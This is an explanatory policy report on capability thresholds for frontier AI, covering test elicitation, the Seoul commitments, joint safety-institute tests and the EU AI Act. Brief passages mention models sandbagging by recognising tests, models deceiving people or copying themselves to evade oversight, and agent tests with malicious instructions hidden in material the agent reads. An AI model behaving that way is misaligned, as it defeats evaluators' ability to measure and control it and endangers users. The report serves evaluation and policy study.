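# How AI evaluators and policymakers coordinate on capability thresholds

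## What a capability threshold is, and who has to agree on it

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability in an AI model that calls for a specified action. The ability might be breaking into computer networks without human help, or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The action might be adding safeguards (measures that keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities), delaying a release, or telling a government. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have included such thresholds in their published safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to work toward shared thresholds.

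Acting on a threshold is harder than writing one down, because the people who measure a model's abilities and the people who may act on the results usually work for different organizations, and neither group can give the other orders. The company tests its own model, and a government institute or another outside organization may test it too. The company's executives decide whether to release the model, and any power to stop them lies with officials who ran none of the tests.

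### Compute, risk and capability

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10²⁵ FLOP at the frontier of early 2025 and 10²⁶ above it, and described 10²⁴ as the cautious choice that might burden developers needlessly. Legislators in the European Union and some US states have written thresholds of this size into law. But better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms raise capability without raising compute, so a small model can be dangerous even when a large one is harmless. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), would therefore use compute only as an initial filter to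 identify models that deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests models and has no regulatory powers) brought together experts from aviation, nuclear power and AI to discuss whether AI could have a similar threshold. According to the OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants pointed out that frontier models keep changing, that there are few past incidents to count, and that nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose system will do. Others replied that nuclear power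 was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That reply has some merit, but a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs where a reactor does one, so there is no obvious end to the list of accidents whose probability would have to be estimated.

Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the standard example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum reports that company frameworks use this type of threshold more than any other. It explains that an ability is more closely tied to harm than a count of operations is, and that developers can already test for abilities but can't yet produce reliable risk estimates. A less flattering reason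 is probably that a risk threshold requires a company to publish how much harm it finds acceptable, which the Forum itself says would involve difficult discussions about values. A capability threshold also depends on a judgment about acceptable harm, but that judgment is less visible.

The Forum acknowledges that a threshold based on ability alone leaves out how people will use a system once it is on the market. Meta's February 2025 framework instead starts from outcomes the company regards as intolerable and works back to the scenarios in which a model could cause them. The OECD warns in its summary that there are no universally accepted definitions, and that some people use "capability threshold" to mean only the level of ability and treat the response separately. Here, the term includes the response, because a level of ability with no action attached is just a measurement.

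### Four steps and five questions

When several bodies share responsibility for a threshold, they have four things to settle. The pathogen example shows how much room each one leaves.

1. **Where the line lies.** "Clear instructions" could mean clear to a trained virologist or clear to a first-year student, and a model might cross one line years before the other.
2. **Whether a model has crossed it.** Nobody will let testers make the pathogen, so they use stand-in tasks and argue about what success on those tasks implies.
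3. **What follows.** The company might add filters and release, release to vetted laboratories only, or hold the model back.
4. **Who is told.** A finding that a model can help make a weapon is useful to a health ministry and also to anyone who wants the weapon.

People who agree on one step may disagree on the next. Two agencies, for example, can accept the same test result and want opposite responses to it. Specialists had not settled the middle steps when they wrote these documents. The Forum's open questions include how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold, and the OECD's summary ends with the question of what actions should follow.

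The answers to five questions show how any arrangement handles the steps, and make it possible to compare cases as different as a European statute and a company's internal policy.

- **Who sets the line?** It may be a legislature, an agency, or the company whose model is at stake.
- **Who measures?** The evaluator, meaning whoever tests the model and reports the result, can be a company team, a government institute or an outside organization. Anyone outside the company depends on it for pre-deployment access, the chance to test a model before release.
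- **Who is told?** This covers the content of the report as well as its recipients, since a one-line verdict and a full set of results support very different decisions.
- **Who may act?** The deciding authority is the official, agency or company body with the power to act on a test result.
- **What happens when they disagree?** Some arrangements have a procedure for this. Many have none.

### What a test can show

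Even after a model has been tested, people can disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold, because evidence that it has is stronger than evidence that it hasn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the version of this argument that later writers cite. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, and no test supplies an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI.

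How far a test result understates a model's ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. They can rewrite prompts, give the model software tools and a program that organizes its work step by step ("scaffolding"), or train it further on similar tasks. Barnett and Thiergart's example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking exercises. The model at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when allowed several. If a threshold had been set at, say, half of the flaws, the first result would have looked comfortably safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know that their current elicitation is the best available.

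The requirement is slightly weaker for misuse by people. Evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do, so a good enough team could in principle give a meaningful finding of "not crossed". Barnett and Thiergart say the team must be better than the attackers, which is plausible for amateurs and doubtful for a state's intelligence service. It helps if evaluators can use a version without safety training or train the model further themselves, but this gives them an advantage over attackers only until someone steals the model. The risk of a model acting on its own is harder still to evaluate, because the model might recognize a test and underperform on purpose ("sandbagging").

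In their frameworks, companies try to leave a margin by testing for precursor abilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. They use the time between the two to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this fails. The gap can be shorter than the interval between tests, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next test. Or both abilities can appear together, for instance because an improvement in method produces both, which leaves no warning period.

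*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that test results set only a lower bound on a model's ability, and makes a stronger claim. It starts from the axiom that an agent's output depends on its input only through what the agent can perceive. An examinee that draws coarser distinctions than its evaluator will give one answer where the evaluator expected two, but an examinee that draws finer distinctions can reproduce whatever the evaluator expects. If that is right, more effort at elicitation stops helping beyond a certain point, and only a more discerning evaluator would help. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI ability, argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a testing configuration unless it includes how the ability was elicited. It also cites work by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, in which elicitation made a larger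 difference to results than the change from one model version to the next.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless is an overcorrection. It says that above a calculable rate of harm, a clean result can be the stronger of the two possible observations. To use invented figures, suppose a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 and a safe model to none. The dangerous model would pass 300 independent prompts only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean run should shift the odds toward "safe" by a factor of about 20. If the dangerous model instead gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, it would pass 97 percent of the time, and a clean run would provide almost no evidence of safety.

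This calculation corrects the slogan that absence of evidence proves nothing, but it applies less to capability thresholds than it seems to. It covers passive benchmarks, where harm occurs at some rate under fixed conditions, while a threshold concerns what a determined person could extract by changing those conditions. For example, more trials of GPT-4 Turbo with the old scaffolding would only have confirmed the 5 percent figure.

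Some frameworks build the asymmetry into their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, quotes one under which the company runs in-depth tests whenever preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities", so doubt leads to more testing rather than a pass. The paper still gives that policy only 50 percent on elicitation, because the policy lists techniques without showing that they match the effort a real attacker would make. Better elicitation before release would not catch everything either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that certain failures of AI agents may show up only in real-world use.

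Two competent evaluators can test the same model with different degrees of effort and honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether it has crossed the threshold. An official who receives only their conclusions cannot tell which to believe, so a joint decision is difficult.

### The missing chain of command

In some parts of government one person has to resolve such doubts. A chain of command is a line of authority in which an order from above binds every level below, and the purchase of American weapons runs along one. (The contrast with civilian government is one of structure, not of uniforms. The acquisition executives of the armed services are themselves civilians.)

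The five questions all have answers on paper there. The military service sets the requirements, and its chief must determine in writing that they are necessary and realistic. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, oversees the measuring. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director must approve the test plan in writing before testing begins, and the contractor's employees may not help run the test unless they would also support the system in combat. Afterwards the director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director sends it to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries and the defense committees of Congress, and the committees receive the same version as the Secretary. Until they have it, the department may not make a final decision to go beyond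 low-rate initial production, the limited early run.

One official, the milestone decision authority, then decides. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) calls this person "the sole and final decision authority", whom boards and staff may advise but not overrule. The official is usually the acquisition executive of the service that runs the program, and records the decision in a signed memorandum. Under the department's directive *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), senior officials who object to a fundamental aspect of the process get a briefing with the Deputy Secretary, but the process continues unless the deputy intervenes. The F-35 fighter went through this sequence. In DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the director recalls signing the fighter's long-awaited test report early in 2024 and sharing it with department leaders and Congress before the full-rate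 production decision on the $2 trillion program.

The director has no veto, because the official must by law wait for the report before deciding but can still decide against it. Weapons testers also have an easier question to answer than AI testers, since a weapon that works in a realistic trial has shown that it can work. An AI company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to show instead that the model cannot do something, and no test fully supports that conclusion.

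Civilian government has no equivalent, for AI models, of the Pentagon's milestone decision authority. Agencies consult one another, but each acts under its own statutes. Testing institutes advise, and UK AISI could not order a company to do anything even if its test results were alarming. A weapons contractor has to accept the Pentagon's decision because the Pentagon is its customer and can decline to buy. An AI company sells to the public, so a government that wants to stop a release needs the legal power to do it.

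The recent history of the Pentagon's independent test office is a reason for caution about concluding that AI needs a single decision-maker with a test office attached. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff. He said this would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. By GAO's figures, the office had 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a fiscal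 year, for several reasons, including staffing. On paper, the director could still take his views straight to the Secretary, but the Secretary also controlled the office's headcount.

Dispersed authority protects against unwelcome test results being withheld or ignored. A tester outside the decision-maker's hierarchy can report them without depending on the recipient for its staff, and a legislature or second agency that gets the same report can notice if the decision-maker ignores it. Dispersed authority also helps evaluators measure what an AI model can do. If every test result is a lower bound, several evaluators using different methods will together come closer to the model's real ability than any one of them, and the strongest performance any of them can document is the one to plan for. A single office using a single method has no other evaluator to show it a higher result that it missed.

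That argument applies to measuring, not to deciding. Extra evaluators add evidence, but giving more parties a say in the decision mostly delays it, since each has to read the report, consult its lawyers and hear from the others before acting. A company with a finished model and a launch date may not wait. A chain of command doesn't guarantee speed either, as the F-35's years of testing show, but it does make a specific official responsible for the decision. When the F-35 report arrived, anyone could say which official had to decide and, later, whether that official had done so. With an AI model, nobody has failed to do an assigned job if the institute finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the ministry reads the finding, and the company considers it and releases the model anyway.

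## The Seoul promise of shared thresholds

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 produced two documents about thresholds, one from companies and one from ministers. Neither has legal force, but they raised the hope that companies and governments in different countries would at least use the same thresholds.

### What companies and ministers signed

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, quoted from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents) requires each framework to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies should define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". If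 no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The company controls nearly everything that would trigger that last promise, even though the promise sounds absolute. It may base its threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or where the model is used. It assesses its own model, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate", and it judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The text has no procedure for when a government disagrees. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The sixteen companies had six home governments between them, and nothing required those governments to give the same advice.

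In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals", which is a firmer commitment than the ministers' statement contains.

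The ministers named two kinds of dangerous ability. One is giving non-state actors meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance when a model deceives people or copies itself without permission. The ministers also planned to share test data and write testing guidelines together. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement. Zhipu had therefore agreed to take input from a government outside the agreement.

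### Paris, India and the missing proposals

The companies kept at least part of their promise. By June 2025, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were among those that had released frameworks, according to a review that month in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined the commitments by February 2025.

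The frameworks cover similar dangers but set separate thresholds. Newman and colleagues, who work on AI security at the University of California, Berkeley, object to differences in scope, unclear methods and the lack of outside accountability. In March 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks and might reach the full threshold within months. Google itself had defined the threshold, run the test and planned the response. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections that it called AI Safety Level 3. No published rule matches levels on one company's scale to levels on the other's.

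Governments had produced less. The ministers' proposals were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, where UK AISI and the OECD discussed risk thresholds with aviation and nuclear specialists. The OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, concludes that the discussions "started this urgent process".

Rapid change and a short accident record make aviation's limit hard to copy, and so does its unit, the flight-hour. Airlines log flight-hours, and one is much like another. A language model has no comparable unit, because an hour spent drafting letters carries a different danger from an hour spent probing a hospital's network.

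Participants in Paris also raised the problem of translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose two governments accept the same yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. To decide how much help a model may give, each must estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would fail without the model. If one government assumes ten such people and the other a thousand, they will set very different capability thresholds for the same risk limit. Participants also warned against using one standard of proof for every danger, since there is a long record of cybercrime but almost none for autonomous AI.

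A company can avoid some of this by starting from outcomes, as Meta does. Testers then ask, in the Frontier Model Forum's description, whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios that lead to an intolerable outcome. This approach is attractive because the scenarios can stay the same while models change. But the word "uniquely" makes the test awkward to use as a shared threshold. Once one company has released a model that enables a scenario, the next company's model no longer does so uniquely, so the least cautious company could loosen the threshold for everyone who uses this test.

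By the time of the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, the governments' testing institutes were planning to compare lessons, try their methods on real uses and set priorities. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out this agenda, which does not include thresholds. Nearly two and a half years after Seoul, no common capability threshold appears to exist. OpenAI used its own threshold when it decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability.

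### Three joint tests

The ministers' promise to work together on testing did produce results. In November 2024, ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members ran joint tests that month and again in February and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later joint tests.

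*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the second exercise, which compared human graders with AI graders on safety tests in several languages. The third tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in steps. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of one test set that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, had built.

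*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise as a study of testing methods and identifies the models only by letter. In one half of the exercise, Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked outright for fraud, some hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read, and some were innocent but carelessly worded. A model passed a task if it behaved safely. Model A, the larger, passed about 46 percent of the time on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. Model B averaged 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35.

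Those figures depend on who did the grading. Human graders and one AI grader disagreed on 15 to 36 percent of runs, again depending on the language. The humans disagreed with a second AI grader on 23 to 41 percent. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure, while some AI graders counted it as a pass. The institutes also had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

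A high pass rate could also reflect incompetence. On tasks about leaking sensitive information, Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its attempts to use tools often failed. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

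The other half of the exercise is more directly relevant to capability thresholds. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute tested two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level ones. The testers agreed on a common setup with ten attempts at each task, then varied one setting at a time. In the table below, temperature controls how random a model's output is, and tokens are the pieces of text it reads and writes.

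| What the testers changed | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Task set, from Intercode to Cybench | 67.5% to 10.5% | 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Extra reasoning instructions (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Step-by-step prompt with an example (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 (Intercode) | Score fell by about 39% | Little change |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no gain | Almost no gain (Intercode only) |

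The choice of task set mattered far more than anything else. In Seah and colleagues' statistical analysis, neither changing the prompt nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Temperature affected only Model E. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models on this point.) These results are mildly reassuring about small differences between laboratories, but they come from two modest models and two new prompts. A thorough change of scaffolding, as in the Naptime project, can have a much larger effect.

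Both models would cross a threshold of "half of a set of hacking tasks" on Intercode but fall far below it on Cybench. If the threshold were 55 percent of Intercode, Model F would cross it with the ordinary prompt but not with the step-by-step one. That difference might be chance. Model F's score with the step-by-step prompt had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across attempts, so the same evaluator could reach a different verdict by repeating the test.

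The two models were also tested under different conditions, even though both ran at the same temperature. Only Model E did worse at high temperatures, probably because Model F's other settings already ruled out unlikely words and Model E's did not.

Some of the failures had little to do with the models' abilities. A search of the Intercode records found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of Model E's failed runs and 40 percent of Model F's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that error caused four of ten attempts to fail. An evaluator who corrected the filename would have reported that the model was more capable.

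Few members could have checked the results themselves. As Adan and colleagues point out, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material into Kiswahili and graded the answers, but there is no record of it running a model. If the network ever declared that a model had crossed a common threshold, some members would have to take the finding on trust.

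### What two countries would have to fix in advance

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The membership stayed the same. The UK became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

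The network then published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe each test separately and in enough detail for others to repeat it, and give the uncertainty in the result. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, also announced the list, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States had not left the network. Members had not agreed on whether evaluations should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. The same gap between capability and risk had troubled the participants in Paris.

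More detailed advice followed in July 2026 with NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It says that evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way, but need not use the same prompts and other settings if the aim is to find out what a model can do. A prompt that suits one model may hide the ability of another. Two countries that want a threshold to mean the same thing therefore need a common rule for how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, which is harder to write than a common prompt. The guide provides part of such a rule by advising evaluators to refine their prompts on one portion of the tasks, take the reported score from a separate portion, and record every setting they tried.

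They also need to be sure they are testing the same thing. The guide warns that different cloud providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. It asks evaluators to record the provider, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) and whether safeguards were switched on. If one country tests a model that refuses dangerous requests and another tests it with refusals disabled, their scores measure different things.

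The rule for counting successes matters just as much. In the third joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A task that a model solves three times in ten adds 0.3 to an average score, but counts as fully solved if one success is enough. The second rule seems better for a threshold about attackers, since an attacker can usually try again.

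The NAAIMES guide leaves out much of what capability thresholds depend on. It covers automatically graded tests, but not agents, attacks on safeguards, expert assessment or studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can help two institutes produce comparable scores but not determine whether those scores cross a threshold. NAAIMES members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

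### Agreeing on a line now or later

The case for a common threshold rests largely on competition. If a company holds back a dangerous model and a rival with a looser threshold releases the same ability a month later, the public gains little and the first company loses customers. Governments that want AI companies to invest in their countries have a similar reason to be slightly more lenient than their neighbors. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds for the whole industry, and they want refusing to release a model to be a real option. They point out that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also would not leave the thresholds to industry groups, which leading developers fund almost entirely.

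The case for waiting is that the tests are not ready. An agreement reached in July 2025 might have adopted the joint exercise's limit of 2.5 million tokens, since doubling it made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI has since reported higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger budgets. An agreement with the old limit would have made later models look weaker than they were. Test sets also become less useful over time, either because every leading model scores near the top or because the answers leak into training data. NAAIMES acknowledges that automated grading also biases evaluators toward abilities that a machine can score.

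That is a good reason to keep particular scores and test sets out of an international agreement, but a much weaker reason to delay agreeing on which abilities matter. The ministers had already named two of those in 2024. Until thresholds are set, companies decide case by case, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, usually after the model is finished. But shared thresholds would do little to stop undercutting unless each party could check that the others were complying, which would require comparable tests.

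Governments could agree on the abilities, commit to telling one another when an evaluator finds one, and let the network revise the tests as methods improve. In a paper that UK AISI summarizes, France's institute advises evaluators to establish before they start what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. Ministers could answer those questions for a common threshold without waiting for better tests, although each government could still respond to the same finding in its own way.

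## The European Union's AI Act: a compute line, a scientific panel and a regulator

The European Union has written into law who decides, a step the ministers in Seoul put off. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the Union's executive, determines which general-purpose models need special precautions, and it can require a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work, and a panel of scientists and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, advise it. A company may release a model without asking anyone first, so this is not approval in the Pentagon's sense.

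Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers have a grace period for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

### How a model enters the strict category

The heaviest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control.

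A model can enter this category in two ways. One, under Article 51, is to have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this definition compares models with each other rather than measuring a particular harm, a model can qualify before anyone has asked whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen. The threshold also rises whenever someone builds a more capable model.

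Comparing every new model with the frontier would take a lot of testing, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The capability test still applies to models below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it has no numerical threshold.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, and according to recitals cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they should know before training ends whether a model will meet the condition. With its notification, a developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines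 require this argument to be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

This puts a heavy burden of proof on the company, because no test can fully show that a model lacks an ability. A safety law should probably place the burden there, although this will frustrate companies whose large models are not very capable. The Commission rejects arguments it finds unsubstantiated, and Article 52 sets no deadline for doing so.

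The other way in is designation, a formal decision by the Commission about a particular model. The Commission can designate on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business customers and other users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
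- its autonomy and scalability
- the tools it can use

The European Commission also lists evaluations of the model's capabilities among the criteria. Because the criteria cover both capability and reach, a model might qualify if it is unremarkable but very widely used, or if it is highly capable but has few users. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" without assigning weights, which gives the Commission a lot of discretion and makes the result hard for companies to predict.

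A company that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

### Why Brussels counts operations

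Recital 111 of the Act describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time the law took effect, and calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The drafters did not claim that compute measures danger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that the law "initially" sets it at 10²⁵.

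Compute is also easier for several bodies to agree on than test scores. Two honest evaluators could get very different scores from the same model, but they should get about the same count of operations from the same training records, and prompting doesn't affect that count. A developer can also calculate compute before the model exists. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release, which is a reason to have a threshold that can be applied earlier.

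A familiar objection to the compute threshold is that efficient developers can build capable models while staying below it. Pinsent Masons discusses the threshold's relevance in light of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for cheap and capable models. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts training compute at 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 therefore competed with much more expensive models at about a third of the EU threshold. Counting synthetic data partly addresses the objection, because a small model trained on a large model's output must include the compute used to generate that output, but it doesn't account for better algorithms.

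The compute line can also cover models that are no longer at the frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* put the frontier at 10²⁵ in early 2025. If that was right, a model of that size is well behind the frontier by late 2026. The law still presumes that it ranks with the most advanced models, and its developer must ask for an exception. Some US state laws use 10²⁶ instead, but a higher fixed number also becomes outdated, and until then it misses models that use compute more efficiently.

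Neither objection is decisive, because the Act mostly uses compute as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Providers can rebut the presumption for a model above the line, and the Commission can designate a model below it. How well the law handles a small, dangerous model therefore depends more on whether officials use that power than on where the line is set.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary", through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. In the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, the compute threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and no benchmark had been added. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, is working on a research project on classification, and the AI Office intends to use the results in further guidance. A benchmark would raise the same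 problems as the institutes' joint tests, where scores depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The Commission would have to specify how testers should elicit a model's capabilities, as well as set a threshold score.

### Sixty scientists and a qualified alert

The scientific panel lets outside experts formally tell the regulator that it has missed something. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. It also requires at least one member from each EU country and each of the three other European Economic Area countries, if a suitable national applies, and allows no more than three from any of them. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these countries.

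Panel members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most are academics. The members listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the risk thresholds paper with Koessler. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

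Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the strict category. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. A simple majority of all members, 31 of 60, must support it.

Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The Office can delay the start of this period by asking for more information, because the alert then doesn't count as complete. If the Office wants to act, it must first inform the Board. It has no duty to investigate, since under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers.

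The regulation sets few rules for closing an alert. When the Office refuses a panel request for information, it must give the panel its reasons, and it reports regularly to the Board on such requests. The regulation has no matching requirement for alerts that the Office closes, and it does not mention alerts among the panel documents made public. The Pentagon's test director sends the same report to Congress and the Secretary of Defense, whereas 31 scientists could warn the Office about a model without any other body learning that the Office had declined to act. Some secrecy is sensible because an alert may describe how to misuse a model, but that is a poor reason to keep the alert from the Board.

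The panel has no right to test a model on its own, although the Commission may appoint its members to run evaluations. To get evidence from a company, the panel's rapporteur for a task can ask the Office to demand documents, if a third of the members agree. The Office also has two weeks to process that request, and only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the documents. Members can prepare an alert at any time, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the Office has requested, so they are apparently not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, including any that contradict the Office.

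### Companies' own tiers and the Office's powers

The EU relies largely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to settle how dangerous a model in the strict category may be. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and is a way to show compliance with the law. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

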